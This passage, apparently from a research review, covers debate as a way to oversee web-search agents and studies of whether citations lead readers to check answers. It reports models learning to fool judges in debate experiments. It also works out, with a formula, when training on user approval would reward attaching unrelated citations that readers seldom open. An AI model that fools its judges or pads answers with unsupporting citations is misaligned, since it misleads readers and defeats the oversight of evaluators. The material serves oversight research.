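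Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions side by side without a critic, and the model learned to fool the judge even faster than with one solution. Although the experiment was in mathematics, it suggests that choosing the better of two answers does not replace having someone look for mistakes. This is relevant to WebGPT, whose reward model learned from comparisons between two answers.

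### Could the debaters search the web?

None of these four studies let debaters search the live web and show the judge pages that it could open.

| Study | What the debaters could use | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | No search or quoted sources described | Nothing outside the debate; participants were told not to look anything up |
| Rahman and colleagues | A fixed set of Google results, some of them misleading | The arguments, but not the sources |
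| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and the proposed answer | The same problem and answer |
| Kenton and colleagues | The problem and the proposed solution | The same problem and solution |

The COVID-19 study comes closest, but GPT-4o expanded the search snippets before the debaters saw them. A debater could therefore quote an expanded snippet accurately and still attribute to a website something it never published.

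Debate may suit web answers better than it suits code or mathematics. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments debate often helped when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could read it too. A person reading a cited answer is like the judge who can't see the passage, since the agent may have read fifty pages and quoted four. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debaters used more evidence from the underlying text as training went on, but found little sign that refuting the other side affected the judge's decision. Debate is supposed to expose cherry-picking through such refutation.

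Some systems combine debate with retrieval. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), agents checking a claim retrieve documents as they debate, and the judge sees a score for how faithfully each agent used them. *Debating Truth* (2025) has two models argue over evidence for and against a claim, but it describes training only the moderator that decides between them. *InspireDebate* (2025) uses a score for debating quality to train a debater that can retrieve web pages, but a debater can score well while arguing for something false.

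As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a search agent by having a rival challenge its citations, although one could exist under another name.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could run this test on a saved copy of part of the web, so that every agent can reach the same pages. The questions should have known answers but conflicting pages, and on some of them most pages should be wrong. Four copies of the same agent would then train in different ways:

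| Training | Who searches | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent | Its answer and quotations |
| Double search | One agent with twice the search budget, told to read both sides | Its answer and quotations |
| Debate | The agent and a rival, with one budget each | Both sides' checked quotations |
| Unchecked debate | The same two | Both sides' quotations, unchecked |

The double-search group controls for the extra searching in a debate, which could improve answers by itself. The last group would show how much the results depend on catching invented quotations.

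The judge should be a weaker model that doesn't have the answers and stays the same throughout training. In the first three groups, a program would reject any quotation that isn't on the cited page, and the judge could open the page to read the surrounding text. Both debaters would have the same word limit. A critic should also earn some reward for agreeing with a correct answer, or it will learn to attack every answer.

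After training, each agent would answer new questions alone. Accuracy is the obvious measure, but the test should also measure cherry-picking:

share of quotations that favor the answer − share of pages read that favor it

The agent that quoted only the two favorable pages about the supplement would score 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A fair answer doesn't have to score exactly zero, because some pages deserve more weight than others. An agent could lower its score by never opening an unfavorable page, so the researchers should repeat the calculation with the pages an independent agent found.

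People should also judge some of the debates, in larger numbers than before. In Carro and colleagues' study, final accuracy was about nine points higher after a debate than after a single adviser. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 490 people in each group.

If the double-search agent were as accurate as the debate agent and cherry-picked no more than it did, debate would have no benefit beyond the extra reading. A worse result for debate would be a judge that became less accurate during training, especially on questions where most pages are wrong. If the judge's accuracy on those questions fell below 50%, training would reward the agents more for defending the popular mistake than for correcting it.

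## Whether citations help readers catch errors

Readers of an ordinary cited answer have to spot weak evidence themselves, without the opponent who would look for it in a debate. The WebGPT paper warned in 2021 that citations could make readers too trusting. Other researchers have since measured how often people question answers and open links, and whether a useless citation still makes an answer more convincing.

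### How often people question an answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, which holds conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to take part in research.

A language model labeled the users' messages. About 369,000 of them replied to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and these fell into three groups:

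- **Accepting.** The user carries on without visible doubt.
- **Checking.** The user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "What's your source for 21 days?"
- **Challenging.** The user disputes the answer, for example "The town's website says 30."

Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny", which made up 28.7% of these replies. This figure is not the share of answers that people verify, because the study left out answers that got no reply and so missed everyone who read an answer, believed it and left. It also had no record of clicks. A challenge may not involve sources, and a user who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

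A conversation's subject predicted scrutiny slightly better than the answer's wording did, but neither predicted it well. Among longer conversations, the most skeptical tenth included 14.0% of those about technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information, and 5.2% of those about writing.

Some features of answers were associated with more scrutiny. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher when an answer expressed uncertainty, 23% higher when it suggested verifying something, and 73% higher when it contained a web address. Challenges rose in much the same way. Chatbots may add links to answers on subjects that people already doubt, so this doesn't show that links make people skeptical.

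Answers often mentioned evidence without linking to it. About 32% referred to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because a small check found that only two-thirds of the detected references to authority had been correctly identified, and the saved conversations had lost many links. Only 0.5% of the saved Perplexity answers contained an address, although Perplexity is built around cited answers.

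### How often people open the links

The best data on clicks come from Google searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages.

They also clicked ordinary results less often when an overview appeared (8% of visits, against 15% without one) and ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%). These differences remained after controlling for query length and form and for differences between people. The researchers could not rule out every other cause, but *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) discusses an experiment that, according to its title, found that AI in search reduces visits to publishers.

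The 1% may be somewhat low. The researchers reconstructed the search pages in April, by which time some overviews had probably changed, and they counted only the first three cited links. But even if the rate were several times as high, readers would leave most citations unopened.

People say they are more careful. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, most often by looking for more information online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. Both findings can be true, since someone who opens one link in a hundred answers still verifies some of the time. Chatbot users may also check more than people who glance at a search summary.

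Making sources more visible helps only a little. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu showed each of 394 people one of four source layouts, including a sidebar and a list at the end of the answer. The more visible layouts led people to hover over sources much more often, but people seldom clicked on one in any layout.

### Do useless citations raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that were Google's top results for the text of the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see its address only when they hovered over it.

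Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. But they estimated that a citation added 0.39 points and that making the citation random removed 0.27, so the conclusion looks doubtful at first glance.

But people could see that a link was irrelevant only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. To lower the average by 0.27, an irrelevant link would have to lower the score by nearly 3 points whenever someone looked. When people checked random citations, the answers averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Most of the 0.27 therefore probably comes from chance differences between the groups of people, and the paper's conclusion may well be right.

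The 7.55 is also close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so a random link does not seem to increase trust among people who look at its address. People who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it, so it is less clear that checking itself lowers trust, which the paper's abstract might suggest. Finding an irrelevant link did not noticeably reduce people's trust in later answers.

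A larger experiment gives stronger evidence. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine public issues. Adding references raised trust, and invented or broken references raised it as much as valid ones. References clearly raised trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about vaccines or gun control.

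Credible sources can also discourage checking. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither cited sources nor a notice advising people to verify made them more likely to do so, and highly credible sources made them less likely. Checking less is sensible if the answer reports its source accurately, but GPT-5, which chose the most suitable sources in CiteTrace, often distorted them.

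### What training on approval would reward

If people trust an answer more because it has a citation, a model trained on their approval can learn to add citations that support nothing. Suppose a citation adds b points to a rating when nobody checks it, and an unsupported one costs p points when a rater finds the problem. If raters check with probability c, adding an unsupported citation changes the average rating by

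(1 − c)b − cp

This is positive whenever c is below b / (b + p). With b = 0.4, about what Ding and colleagues found, and an assumed penalty of 2 points, such citations lose points on average only if raters check more than 17% of the time. If raters check 10% of the time, the model gains 0.16 points on average.

A citation that supports the claim would earn the full 0.4, so training would still favor real evidence when it is easy to find. But when the model finds none, it would score higher by attaching an unrelated link than by leaving the claim uncited.

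The danger depends on who rates the answers. WebGPT's paid labelers had to read the references before choosing an answer, so c was high. Ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button don't have to, so a company that trained on their votes would get many ratings from people who never opened a link. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a study of 21 crowd workers, found that showing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. The workers' trust did not always match the quality of the answers. None of these studies trained a model on the ratings, so the effect on training is a prediction.

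### Lower trust is not better judgment

A warning can make people more cautious without helping them find errors. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a reader accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The table compares a general warning, which lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, with a design that lowers only the rate for wrong answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
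|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76 |
| General warning | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 |
| Help with wrong answers only | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

The warning catches four more errors but makes the reader reject 16 more right answers. A warning that lowers both rates equally improves decisions only if more than half of the answers are wrong. (If accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer, as with drug doses, a warning can be worthwhile sooner.)

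Highlighting uncertain text may work like the general warning. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence passages in orange and, in some answers, also highlighted high-confidence passages in green. Both versions lowered trust, and people clicked less and spent less time on the answers. The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed mistakes, so it can't show whether the highlighting helped them judge the answers better.

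Earlier results on highlighting are mixed. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which highlighting confidence helped people catch errors. It also describes tests in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve their judgment.

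### Confidence labels and supporting passages

Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63. They rated answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62. The label therefore affected their ratings about as much as correctness did, and the researchers found no sign that its effect differed between correct and incorrect answers.

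Warren and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so they carried no information about which answers were right. Accurate labels would have slightly improved people's judgments of the answers. Labels from an overconfident search agent would mostly make wrong answers more believable. Other answers in the experiment had icons showing their sources, but participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment didn't measure how much checking them would help.

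People can also interpret the same label differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Showing readers the evidence itself is a more direct approach. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built an interface that splits an answer about scientific papers into claims and matches each one to passages in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant findings the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited text written by a language model, once with this interface and once with ordinary citations.

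People trusted the model less when they saw the detailed evidence, but they changed its text by about the same amount. Their time was limited, and some found the screen cluttered. The researchers measured how much of the text people changed, which doesn't show whether they corrected mistakes, since fixing a wrong number changes very little text.

The evidence is most encouraging for sources that people actually use. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, cited by both Warren and colleagues and Martin-Boyle and colleagues, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. People who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the model, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Warren and colleagues also describe a study in which people engaged more with evidence when they could expand it within the page than when they had to follow a link.

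Being able to search the web may not be enough for readers to catch errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people judged a chatbot's answers and could search the web, but many still relied on wrong answers, especially when the chatbot was warm and friendly. Those who consulted another AI system judged the answers more accurately, while searching the web was not associated with accuracy. People chose how to check, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each method.

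### Marking the citations that fail

Since readers open so few links, a program could check every citation and mark the ones that seem unsupported. Suppose 31 of every 100 citations are bad, as in CiteTrace, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both good and bad ones. It would flag about 28 of the 31 bad citations and 7 of the 69 good ones. About four out of five flags would be correct, so they would be much more useful than a warning on every answer.

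The wording of the flag would matter. The page GPT-5 cited for its Covid-19 survival figure supported the figure but did not state it. The flag "This page does not state this figure" would have prompted readers to look more closely, while "unreliable claim" would have led some of them to reject the figure.
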